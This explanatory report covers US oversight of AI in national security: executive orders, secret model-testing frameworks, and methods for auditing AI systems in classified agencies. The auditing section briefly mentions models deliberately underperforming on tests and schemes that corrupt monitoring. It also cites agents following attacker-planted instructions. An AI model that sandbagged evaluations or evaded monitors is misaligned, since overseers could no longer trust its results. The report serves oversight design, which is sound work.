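Ashley Deeks, who coined the term "double black box", proposes that Congress pass a law, modelled on the covert action statute, to govern high-risk uses of AI in national security. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) reports that the president would have to approve such uses. Deeks also wants regular reports to Congress, a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, a Joint Committee on AI with permanent staff, and an expert board modelled on the privacy board. Inside the executive branch, lawyers would help decide early whether to use an AI tool and what data it should rely on, and several agencies would jointly review the riskiest tools.

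| Failure | How it shows | What Deeks offers | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few people know | The agency's own inspector or most of its lawyers lack access | Presidential approval and reports to Congress | A limit on restricted briefings |
| Nobody briefed understands the technology | Members ask about cost and law but not error rates | A joint committee with staff, and an expert board | Guaranteed access to compartments for those experts |
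| Members cannot discuss what they hear | They have no notes, and no aide attends | Little directly | The right to bring a cleared lawyer and a technical aide |
| The programme supplies all the evidence | Every figure comes from the same office | Early review by lawyers and other agencies | Access to raw records and independent tests |

If the law had required presidential approval, nobody could have run Venona without telling the president. Copying the rest of the covert action statute would be riskier, because it lets the president restrict briefings to the Gang of Eight, the party and intelligence committee leaders in Congress. A new law could instead allow restricted briefings for a single period of, say, 90 days, and let each member bring two cleared aides from the start.

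Faiza Patel's main objection is that covert action rules assume separate events that someone can report, while an AI system may run all day. A system that sorted 10,000 intercepted messages a day (an invented figure) would make 3.65 million decisions a year, and no committee could use a notice of each. The covert action statute partly addresses this by requiring a new notice when an approved action changes significantly, and it lists factors to consider, such as the risk to life and the need for new legal powers. An AI law could require notice when an agency replaces the model, gives it a new task, lets it act without human approval or finds that its error rate has passed an agreed level. The agency would still measure the error rate itself, so Patel is right to ask whether committee staff could evaluate such figures, and whether they would need case studies or simulations.

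A joint committee on AI would have a precedent in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American nuclear programme from 1946 to 1977. It had its own expert staff and a legal right to be kept "fully and currently informed", a phrase that intelligence law later adopted. Its members understood the subject far better than Senator Thomas had in 1944, but critics said they also became the programme's most loyal supporters, and Congress eventually abolished the committee. A joint committee on AI could also become a loyal supporter of the programme it oversees, particularly because, as Patel notes, both parties see AI as the key to competing with China. An expert board with fixed terms and no role in funding the programme would be less likely to do so.

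Deeks expects the surveillance court to ask about a system's training data and error rates when the government wants to use AI for surveillance. Patel doubts that the court would ask unprompted and suggests that Congress require the government to disclose this information. The phone records programme supports Patel's doubt, because the judges did not discover for themselves that the government had described it falsely.

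Deeks hopes that technology companies and foreign allies can also act as checks, because the government needs their help. In Just Security, she argues that allies will have some visibility into the tools the military is buying. Patel thinks companies are too eager for government work to act as a check. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon supports Deeks's view, but the Pentagon's decision to cut the company off may discourage other companies from resisting. Even a company that wins limits on how its models are used can do little to check whether a classified user keeps to them. Allies are useful mainly when they disagree, and even then they may change little, as when the CIA kept Crypto AG going after its German partner left.

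### Overseers and whistleblowers in 2026

Until June 2026, most American rules on AI in national security came from the president. A 2024 memorandum required agencies to list their high-impact AI systems every year, and Patel wanted them to publish unclassified summaries. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, reports that President Trump's June directive, NSPM-11, rescinded that memorandum. The 2024 memorandum came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and set minimum safeguards for others, and EPIC says the new directive has no equivalent. The case for putting such rules in a statute is much stronger now that a president has removed them by directive.

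Several of the bodies that Deeks would rely on had been weakened by the start of 2026. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Trump also removed three of the four members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board that January, leaving one member when a quorum requires three. Its staff could still publish work, including a 2025 report on facial recognition at airports, but the board could not formally start a new investigation. Patel also described sweeping cuts to the staff of oversight offices.

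Expertise in Congress is hard to measure because the intelligence committees do not publish how many of their staff could evaluate an AI system. Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. A technically trained aide with a written record could probably have settled the dispute over Senator Warner's claim that Mythos had broken into classified systems.

The remaining check is that an employee with a clearance can report a problem. Under a 1998 law, the employee takes an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the agency head has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. If it is not, the employee may still go to the committees, but must first get the agency head's instructions for doing so securely. Later rules forbid agencies from punishing employees or contractors for using these channels, including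 by revoking their clearances. The rules do not protect anyone who gives classified information to the press.

Using the official channels does not guarantee safety. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, helped Pentagon inspectors investigate Trailblazer, a surveillance project that cost more than $1 billion and never worked properly. Their report supported much of the criticism, but the agency kept it classified. Drake later talked to a reporter, and in 2010 prosecutors charged him under the Espionage Act. The case collapsed the next year, and he pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. For an engineer at an AI company who works inside an agency, the risk now also depends on the appeal over Mark Zaid's clearance. If courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, the ban on retaliation protects the engineer much less.

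The channel is weakest when the complaint is about the agency head. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. By law, the complaint's route to Congress depended on her instructions. According to press reports, it was so highly classified that officials argued for months about how to send it, and the Gang of Eight did not see it until February 2026. Gabbard's office called the allegations baseless and denied obstructing the complaint.

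## How the United States tests frontier AI under classified rules

The main American rules on frontier AI and national security date from one week in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up government testing of companies' best models before release. On 5 June he signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers AI inside the military and the intelligence agencies. A week later the Commerce Department showed it could take a model off the market without relying on either document.

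### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the testing rules. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) 60 days to build a classified test and a voluntary framework for the companies that make the models.

The test is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. It measures advanced cyber capabilities, and a model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The tasks and the threshold are not public. No other ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify under the order's text. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order requires no report to Congress. The Congressional Research Service's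 *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress in July, could only point out that the order does not define its central term.

The director of the NSA then decides what is covered. The director has to consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, but does not need their agreement. The order does not make clear whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. A developer can ask whether its model is covered and presumably gets an answer, but the order provides no appeal and creates no enforceable rights. Congress and the public learn the answer only if the company or an official tells them. The director also has a conflict of interest, because the NSA has explored using Mythos against foreign networks and wants models that are good at this.

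Next, a developer can let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Those partners may get the model well before the public does, though news reports often describe this step as a review before public release. There is no minimum period. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to find some risks, and that a federal store of sensitive details about models would attract thieves. The 30 days count back from a planned release, so a company that keeps its best model for its own use never reaches this step, and a longer review would not change that. Stix and colleagues expect companies to keep some of the most advanced systems in-house.

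Developers and officials also choose the trusted partners together. The stated aims are secure innovation and better protection for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks, but the order gives no criteria for choosing them. A developer knows which partners got its own model, but a hospital that was left out would not know why and might not know that a list existed. The order does not require anyone to show the list to Congress.

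Finally, a public clause in the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only that section, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws.

### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, sent Anthropic a letter restricting its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg, not the department, published the letter. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit over the government's AI rules, gives the most detailed timeline. It alleges that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that public access to both models stopped worldwide. Mythos 5 came back first for a limited set of trusted partners. Government agencies had picked them without publishing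 their names or the criteria. The bureau lifted all the controls on 30 June.

This account comes from one side in a lawsuit, but the main events are not in doubt. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that the government used export controls to take the models off the market, then worked with Anthropic on security before the models returned.

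Protect Democracy says nobody had ever used this export control authority to restrict access to an AI model, and it is doubtful that the authority extends that far. Export controls limit what people may send to foreigners. When someone in Paris types a question into a chatbot, the model's weights stay in a data centre, and for years the bureau's guidance treated the use of software over the internet as a service, not an export. A rule from January 2025 would have controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

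Americans lost access too, probably because showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export, and no company could check the nationality of all its users in ninety minutes.

Anthropic would have had trouble challenging the controls in court. The main export control statute exempts the department's decisions from the law normally used to challenge agencies, which leaves mostly constitutional claims, and courts take much longer than the 18 days the controls lasted. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that in late August a federal judge found the government's other measures against the company, including the Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label, "illegal and baseless". By then the dispute with the Pentagon was about six months old.

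After the letter, it became harder to call the testing scheme voluntary. A developer can still decline to take part, but it knows that the government may shut down its model after launch, which is far more expensive than delaying the launch by a few weeks. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that in late June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving each partner individually. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that this amounts to "soft compliance", because a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Later that month, Google said it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber.

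### The civilian testing centre

Before June, the government's main tester of frontier models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST. It had agreements with companies to test their models before and after release, and published some of its findings. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the centre. On 26 June Budd wrote to the White House about reports that the centre had orders to stop publishing its test results.

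Senator Budd praised the NSA's expertise and agreed with the administration that foreign theft and sabotage of AI were real dangers, but asked officials to let the centre work alongside the agency and publish "to the extent possible". Budd's letter cited the centre's evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The September 2025 evaluation found that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average twelve times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted. This finding is useful to any business choosing a model, and publishing it reveals nothing about American systems.

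The order had already weakened the centre's position. The NSA director decides which models are covered, and the Commerce Department is only consulted, through NIST's director. NIST has lost the trust of many cryptographers before, by accepting the NSA's Dual_EC_DRBG algorithm. By August, according to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, the plan was for various administration officials to review models, with no single office in charge. The centre may still do much of the technical work, but outsiders can no longer count on reading the results.

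The centre could withhold the details that would help an attacker and still publish a model's overall score, as it did before.

### NSPM-11

The order covers companies' models before release, while the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers their use by the military and the intelligence agencies.

NSPM-11 rescinded the 2024 memorandum on AI and replaced its safeguards with a short passage on accountability. The passage bars agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". It also says that commanders and agency heads remain responsible for obeying the law at every level of command. EPIC calls this "lip service", which seems about right for the passage itself, because the surveillance ban covers only surveillance that is already illegal and commanders are not required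 to measure anything or report to anyone.

But the memorandum also told officials to write a policy for governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, and to keep it close to the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate." Those rules require testing and an impact assessment before an agency uses AI for decisions with serious consequences. Copying them would restore some of what the 2024 safeguards did, but the qualifier leaves officials plenty of room to depart from them.

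The limits on suppliers are much more specific. Agencies must make sure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that their staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require a report to Congress.

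The rule against unapproved changes is sensible, since test results mean little if the supplier can swap the model afterwards. The rule against disabling a system is more troubling, because it takes away a supplier's strongest means of enforcing limits on how the government uses its model. It looks like a response to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Deeks hoped that companies could act as a check on secret uses of AI. Under this rule, a company can still object or refuse to sign the next contract, but it is not supposed to be able to switch the model off.

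| Due date | What officials had to produce |
|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | An update to the directive on autonomous weapons |
| 3 September 2026 | The policy on governing AI in national security systems |
| 3 September 2026 | A classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" |
| 3 October 2026 | A joint strategy for managing AI risks, and standard methods for testing models |

The memorandum does not require anyone to tell the public whether officials met these dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether a classified annex is finished, late or abandoned. The autonomous weapons directive is the easiest for outsiders to follow, since the Defense Department published the 2023 version. The testing methods may be published "where appropriate", after a White House review. They matter most for oversight, because without them an overseer with a security clearance cannot easily tell whether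 an agency tested a model properly.

### The framework since August

On 3 August, the White House announced that the voluntary framework for companies was complete. It would not release the text, although the order classifies only the benchmark. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August, more than ten companies went to the White House to go through the framework.

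Outsiders know about the framework's contents mainly from people briefed on those meetings. They told Axios that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit models nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

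The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts these models after release. This exclusion has some justification, because outsiders can test an open model themselves once it is out, and burdening American open models could push users towards Chinese ones. But early testing, if it is worth doing at all, is most valuable for open models, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A developer can still withdraw a closed model after release, as Anthropic did in June.

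Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, adds that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A small company might therefore not know how to prepare for a review that its largest competitors helped design. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House in September to release the text.

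Protect Democracy used the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records, to ask four agencies for the framework on 7 August, and sued them on 1 September. It requested the procedures, the participants and the legal basis, but not the classified benchmark or threshold. It also requested the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the order created to coordinate the repair of software flaws. The White House has not said which companies take part in GOLD EAGLE or what law authorizes it.

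The first records came in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. The two sides had also reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to produce the key documents.

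The refusal came on 30 October, with a list of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the list, which has 30 records totalling 60 pages:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cites national security, among other grounds.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order, from May, is the only record it offered on legal authority. It claims legal privilege and the confidentiality of internal advice.
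- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, nearly all emails, naming the trusted partners cleared for early access. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists.

The third claim is the most reasonable, because a company's customer list is valuable to its competitors. The government could still have released the number of partners or their industries. The messages also begin on 25 June, more than a month before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing partners before they had settled the rules.

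The national security claim is harder to reconcile with what officials said in August. That exemption protects only properly classified information, so either the official who implied that the framework was unclassified was mistaken, or someone classified it later. Government rules allow an agency to classify a document after a member of the public has requested it, but only if a senior official takes part in or directs the decision. If the framework was already classified on 4 August, everyone who read it at the White House needed a clearance. The letter refers to "grave damage" to national security, which does not exactly match any of the three official levels of harm.

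As of early December, news reports showed no ruling on these claims, and the framework was still unpublished. Meanwhile, the administration had turned to promises from companies. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies signed a joint commitment in September to independent audits and strong internal controls. On 4 December, *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cited a White House statement that companies would set minimum oversight standards by 31 January 2027 and hire an outside auditor. Such promises may improve safety inside the companies, but no one can learn from them how the government's own reviews work.

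In an October article for the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) described the arrangement as licensing in all but name. That is too strong for the framework as reported, since developers may skip the review and open models are exempt. But it fits early access, where officials clear named customers by email, and it fits what happened in June, when Anthropic needed the government's permission to bring its models back.

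### Should the threshold be secret?

Supporters of secrecy can argue that a published threshold would help attackers by showing them which models the NSA considers dangerous. It would also let developers aim just below it. If models that solved at least 60 of 100 hacking tasks were covered, a company could avoid review by building one that solved 59 and was almost as dangerous.

The second argument does not fit this scheme very well. The order keeps the assessments from the public but lets officials share them with developers, who are the ones with a reason to aim for low results. The review is also voluntary, so a developer can avoid it by not asking for one.

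A better argument for hiding the tasks is that public tasks would end up in the data that companies use to train models, and a model could then score well by remembering answers. Public tasks might also reveal which kinds of network the NSA finds hard to enter. AI researchers commonly keep test questions private for the first reason. But the government can publish the number of tasks, the error rate and the retest procedure while keeping the tasks themselves secret.

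Those details matter because test results can be wrong by chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 55% chance of solving each of 100 separate tasks, and that the threshold is 60. The model should fall below the threshold, but it would reach 60 by luck about 18% of the time. With 400 tasks and the same 60% threshold, that would drop to about 2.5%. A developer that knew the length of the test and its own score could ask for a rerun, while one that knew only the label could not tell whether it had been unlucky.

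Keeping the threshold secret from the public does not justify keeping it from Congress, since the NSA could give it to members in a classified report. Existing law may not require such a report, however. The intelligence committees must be kept informed of intelligence activities, and testing an American company's product before release is not clearly an intelligence activity.

Protect Democracy also argues that courts cannot review rules that nobody can identify. It worries that officials who decide privately which customers get a model early could reward friends and punish critics. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the government's list of withheld records does not include any criteria for choosing partners, so an honest official would have a hard time disproving a charge of favouritism.

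### What an outsider should be able to find out

A reasonable test of the arrangement is whether an outsider without a clearance can answer a few basic questions about it.

| Question | What an outsider could learn by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which models does the review cover? | Advanced closed models, according to Axios' sources. The threshold is secret. |
| Who decides? | The NSA director, under the order. Axios describes a wider group of officials. |
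| How many models has the government reviewed? | Only what companies and reporters have disclosed. |
| Who gets early access, and why? | Some partners are customers of the developers. The criteria are not public. |
| What happens to a developer that refuses? | Nothing, under the order. The June letter suggests that this may not be the whole answer. |
| How can a developer challenge the label? | The order provides no way. |
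| What law allows this? | The White House has named no statute for the framework. |

Only the answer to the first question could plausibly help an attacker. The government could answer the other six in a two-page document without revealing any test tasks. The arrangement may still be finding dangerous flaws before release, and participating companies may be satisfied with it, but outsiders and most members of Congress have no way to check.

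### Bills that would change it

Congress has several proposals for replacing voluntary testing, but they don't all address the same problem. The Congressional Research Service lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, H.R. 6356, as a bill that would require evaluations before release. It mainly concerns discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, so it would do little about a model that can hack. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, is more relevant because it would provide for security testing and transparency for frontier models.

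An older, stricter Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. A developer that refused and released its model anyway would be fined at least $1 million a day. The House also has a bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask how it evaluates models and to question the basis for the export controls on Anthropic. They wanted open rules set in federal law instead of changing instructions from the White House.

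Outside Congress, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes treating AI somewhat like nuclear materials. The government would publish hazard levels within six months and require stronger safeguards at each higher level. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction and loss of control as well as cyberattacks, and officials would test them against real incidents. Publishing the levels would make the rules much easier to contest, but it would also let developers aim for test results below a given level, so the test tasks would still have to stay secret.

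The companies disagree about what Congress should do. According to 高, Anthropic wants mandatory testing and would let the government block dangerous models, while OpenAI wants one national standard to replace state laws. Google prefers voluntary audits by an independent body under federal supervision. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia oppose early limits on the models themselves and argue that open models improve competition and cyber defence.

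A much smaller law could fix most of the current system's problems. It could require the NSA to tell Congress the threshold in secret and to publish each year how many models it reviewed, how many were covered and how long the reviews took. It could also let a developer appeal to someone outside the NSA, and require the Commerce Department to explain any emergency shutdown to Congress within a few days. None of this would require publishing the benchmark or deciding whether testing should be compulsory.

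## Auditing an AI system in a classified setting

Testing a model before release does not show how an intelligence agency later modifies it or uses it with the agency's own data. For example, an agency might adapt a commercial model to flag intercepted messages that suggest a planned attack. Officials might say that the system rarely makes mistakes and that an analyst reviews every flagged message. In an audit, someone from outside the agency would check both claims using non-public information.

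### Who has a legal right to look

The main AI laws would not give an auditor access to a classified site. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the exclusion covers contractors as well as ministries. The final text, published by the Council of the European Union, bases the national security part of the exclusion on each member state's sole responsibility for national security.

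The exemption depends on how a system is used. A company that sells one product to armies and hospitals has to comply, and so does a police force that adopts a system built for intelligence work. But the Act doesn't cover an intelligence agency's use of a civilian product for national security. In the example, the developer might have to give European regulators documents about the public model, while the agency would not have to give them anything about its adapted version.

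Verfassungsblog, a legal blog, points out that national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security, and that a future court ruling could narrow the exception. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) has since amended the Act, mainly to simplify it for companies and to ban systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has its own AI convention. Governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, as long as those activities respect international law and democratic institutions (Council of Europe, 2024). The convention does not cover national defence at all. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption". That is slightly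 too strong, because the exemption is conditional, but the clause does not name anyone to check that a secret programme meets the condition.

In the United States, state transparency laws apply to the companies. California enacted the best-known, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. About every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers dropped a requirement to publish these assessments and made the summaries confidential. The law firm ZwillGen adds that developers may redact their published documents to protect national security.

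A federal agency's use of a model on its own classified network is not the developer's internal use, and a state generally cannot order a federal agency to report to it. Oversight therefore falls to inspectors general, congressional committees and other cleared overseers, who have a right to ask questions but no established method for auditing an AI system.

### What a full audit needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed method, though it was written for companies. Auditors would look at four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction. An auditor of an intelligence agency would also have to look for unlawful surveillance by the agency itself.

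The auditors would examine the whole organisation, because a correct finding about one system can be misleading about the rest. The agency's main system might be well controlled while another office runs a version without safeguards. Someone might change a setting the week after the audit. A model that is harmless by itself might become dangerous once staff connect it to other tools. A thief might copy the weights from a badly protected server even if the user interface is well protected. Compartments make it especially likely that an auditor will miss a version without safeguards, since an auditor admitted to one compartment cannot see the versions running in the others.

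Auditors should have no financial stake in the organisation they audit and should not depend on it for much of their income. In other industries, one client can often provide no more than 10 or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. The auditors' conclusions should lapse when the system changes significantly. Outsiders should get at least a summary of what the auditors examined, what they concluded and how sure they are.

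### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels. They estimate, very roughly, that an audit at the first level costs $300,000 to $600,000 and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors test one system, with its safety filters on and off, and read a limited set of documents. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and obvious gaps in the paperwork, but they take most of what the organisation tells them on trust. In the example, they could count the system's mistakes on test messages, but they would have to accept the agency's word that analysts review every label. A small team with security clearances could carry out this audit in one secure room.

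The second level takes months and costs about $1 million or more. Auditors interview staff, read records of past incidents, repeat some of the organisation's own tests and confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. They could also check who reviewed each label in a sample and for how long, which would expose analysts who approve hundreds an hour without reading them. An audit at this level can reveal sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but it relies on the sample being typical and on nobody actively lying. It also requires operational records, which an agency will be much less willing to show than a test interface.

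At the third level, auditors stay for years, can examine anything, including the weights, and use automated monitoring. Someone other than the audited organisation pays them. They should catch most concealment, though not a sophisticated scheme that corrupts the monitoring itself. Compartments deny access by default, so an agency head would have to reverse that default and let the auditors see everything unless there is a reason to withhold it.

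The fourth level assumes that the organisation is trying hard to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. They also offer rewards to whistleblowers, who in a secret programme would have to report to an inspector general because telling an outsider could be a crime. Either of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 the paper judged the third level very difficult and the fourth infeasible, though the fourth might become feasible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

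It recommends the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The second is also a sensible target for an agency. For instance, the NSA gave the surveillance court a false description of its phone records system, the kind of error that auditors find by comparing a policy with the logs. Catching the CIA's inaccurate accounts of its interrogations would have required an audit at the third level.

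### Choosing and clearing the auditors

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a paper on auditing government AI, recommends that agencies build their own audit units but warns that these may share the blind spots of the teams they review. Such units are the quickest to set up because their staff already have clearances. The paper's alternatives include inspectors general, the GAO, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a central White House office for the systems with the greatest impact. A central office could compare agencies, but it would work for the president, who may have approved the programme under audit. The GAO is the most independent of these, although current rules keep it out of most core intelligence work.

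The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for classified tests of companies' models. These centres are a good choice for that work because they have cleared staff and secure buildings, and do not take money from the developers they would assess. They are less suited to auditing the NSA's own use of a model, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors several of them.

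Private and academic specialists know the most about frontier models, but few have clearances, and getting one can take many months. The government could clear a pool of them in advance and have an inspector general or the GAO lead each audit. Many of the best candidates will have worked for a developer or an agency recently. Brundage and colleagues would let recent company employees do narrow technical tasks on an audit but not lead it, and the same rule would work for former agency staff.

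### Access to weights, data, logs and staff

A company usually holds both its model and the records of how it uses that model. In a classified setting, the developer may control the weights while the agency controls the data and logs. Each has secrets from the other, so an auditor needs permission from both.

Auditors can be given access to the weights in three main ways. They can query the model, which exposes the least but makes it hard to tell whether the model is deliberately underperforming on tests. They can study the weights in a guarded room, which allows much deeper examination but puts the most valuable file within reach of more people. Or they can send in analysis software that returns only its results. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this last method using protected areas on specialised chips, but only with small systems that were not in real use.

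The logs are more useful than the weights for checking the agency's two claims, because they record what the system labelled, what the analyst did next and whether anyone overruled it. The agency could give auditors invented messages and logs, which would protect its sources but would not show what analysts actually do. It could choose real examples itself, but it might choose flattering ones. The best option is for auditors to draw a random sample and read it on the agency's premises, with the names of human sources covered.

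Auditors also need to talk to staff without a supervisor in the room. Staff in a compartment may refuse to talk without written confirmation that the auditor is allowed to hear their answers, so the agency should issue it before the interviews start.

### Testing on a closed network

A classified network has no connection to the internet, so auditors have to bring in their tests on a disk, which security staff will inspect. If those staff pass the questions to the team that runs the system, the team can prepare for them. To prevent this, security staff from another agency could inspect the disk, or auditors could test a copy of the system on a machine that the inspector general controls. Auditors who use a copy have to show that it has the same settings as the original. Testing the live system is the most realistic choice, but analysts could mistake a fake attack message for a real one and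 investigate it.

NSPM-11 bans suppliers from making unapproved changes to a model. This makes auditing easier in one respect, because the model should stay the same between the audit and its use. The agency can still change the instructions and tools the model uses.

Auditors should also run the same tests on the public version of the model. If the public version has a 2% error rate and the agency's version has a 6% error rate, adapting the model for the agency probably made it worse. The agency might be able to publish a comparison such as "no worse than the public model" even if it could not publish a score. Auditors cannot assume that good results for the public model apply to the agency's version, because a version made for a government customer may have different safeguards.

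Many national security tasks have no known correct answer against which to grade an AI system. For *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened almost 80,000 research records and found only 12 papers on evaluating AI for foreign policy. They recommend splitting these tasks into smaller ones that people can check, and using synthetic scenarios where the real ones are secret. For example, an auditor may be unable to judge whether a forecast of a foreign leader's next move was good, but can check whether the system quoted an intercepted message correctly.

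### What a clean test result means

Suppose the auditors give the system 300 independent test messages and it labels all of them correctly. If its true error rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean run would be

0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%

At 95% confidence, the result supports only the claim that the error rate is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 1,000 failures in 100,000 uses. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure support a rate below about 3/n, so supporting a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

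The tests also have to be independent. If the 300 messages are 30 scenarios, each reworded ten times, they may provide little more evidence than 30 tests. The upper limit on the failure rate would then be about 9.5%, or 9,500 failures in 100,000 uses. The limit also applies only to messages like the ones in the test, so it may not hold once an enemy learns what confuses the system and writes messages to exploit that.

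If an agency announces that its system "passed with no failures" but withholds the number of tests, a reader cannot usefully bound the error rate. Ten tests without a failure, for example, would support only the claim that the rate is below about 26%. If the agency gives the number but not the kind of test, the reader has a bound for an unknown set of messages, which may have been easy. If it withholds both, the reader learns only that someone claims to have tested the system, and the credibility of that claim depends on who made it.

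Publishing the number of tests would rarely help an enemy. The agency could also describe the tests in general terms, for example by saying whether they used real past messages or invented ones. Auditors should file their test plan with the inspector general before they begin, so that nobody can run five rounds and report only the best.

### Reporting and following up

The simplest option is a single classified report. It protects the most information and lets auditors write freely, but the agency can bury it, as the NSA did with the inspectors' report on its failed Trailblazer project. Alternatively, the auditors could write a full report for the agency head, the inspector general and the intelligence committees, and a separate version for the public. The public version would give the scope, the assurance level, the number of tests, the main conclusion and any area the auditors could not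 examine. The auditors would also state whether it is a fair summary of the full report.

Writing a separate public version is better than blacking out parts of the full report, which may leave nothing readable. A careful reader could still compare public versions from successive years and notice, for instance, that the agency had begun auditing a new kind of system. This risk is a reason to describe systems broadly, but not to withhold the public version altogether.

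The agency and the auditors will sometimes disagree about what the public can see. For companies, Brundage and colleagues propose arbitration. A private arbitrator has no power to declassify anything, however, so a classified audit needs a different kind of appeal:

- **The existing appeals panel.** The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel can overrule an agency, but its backlog would delay the answer.
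- **A new panel of cleared judges with a 60-day deadline.** This would be faster and more independent, but Congress would have to create it.
- **A refusal to endorse the summary.** The auditors could publish one sentence saying that they do not consider the public version fair. Readers would not learn why, but they would get the warning immediately and without any secrets.

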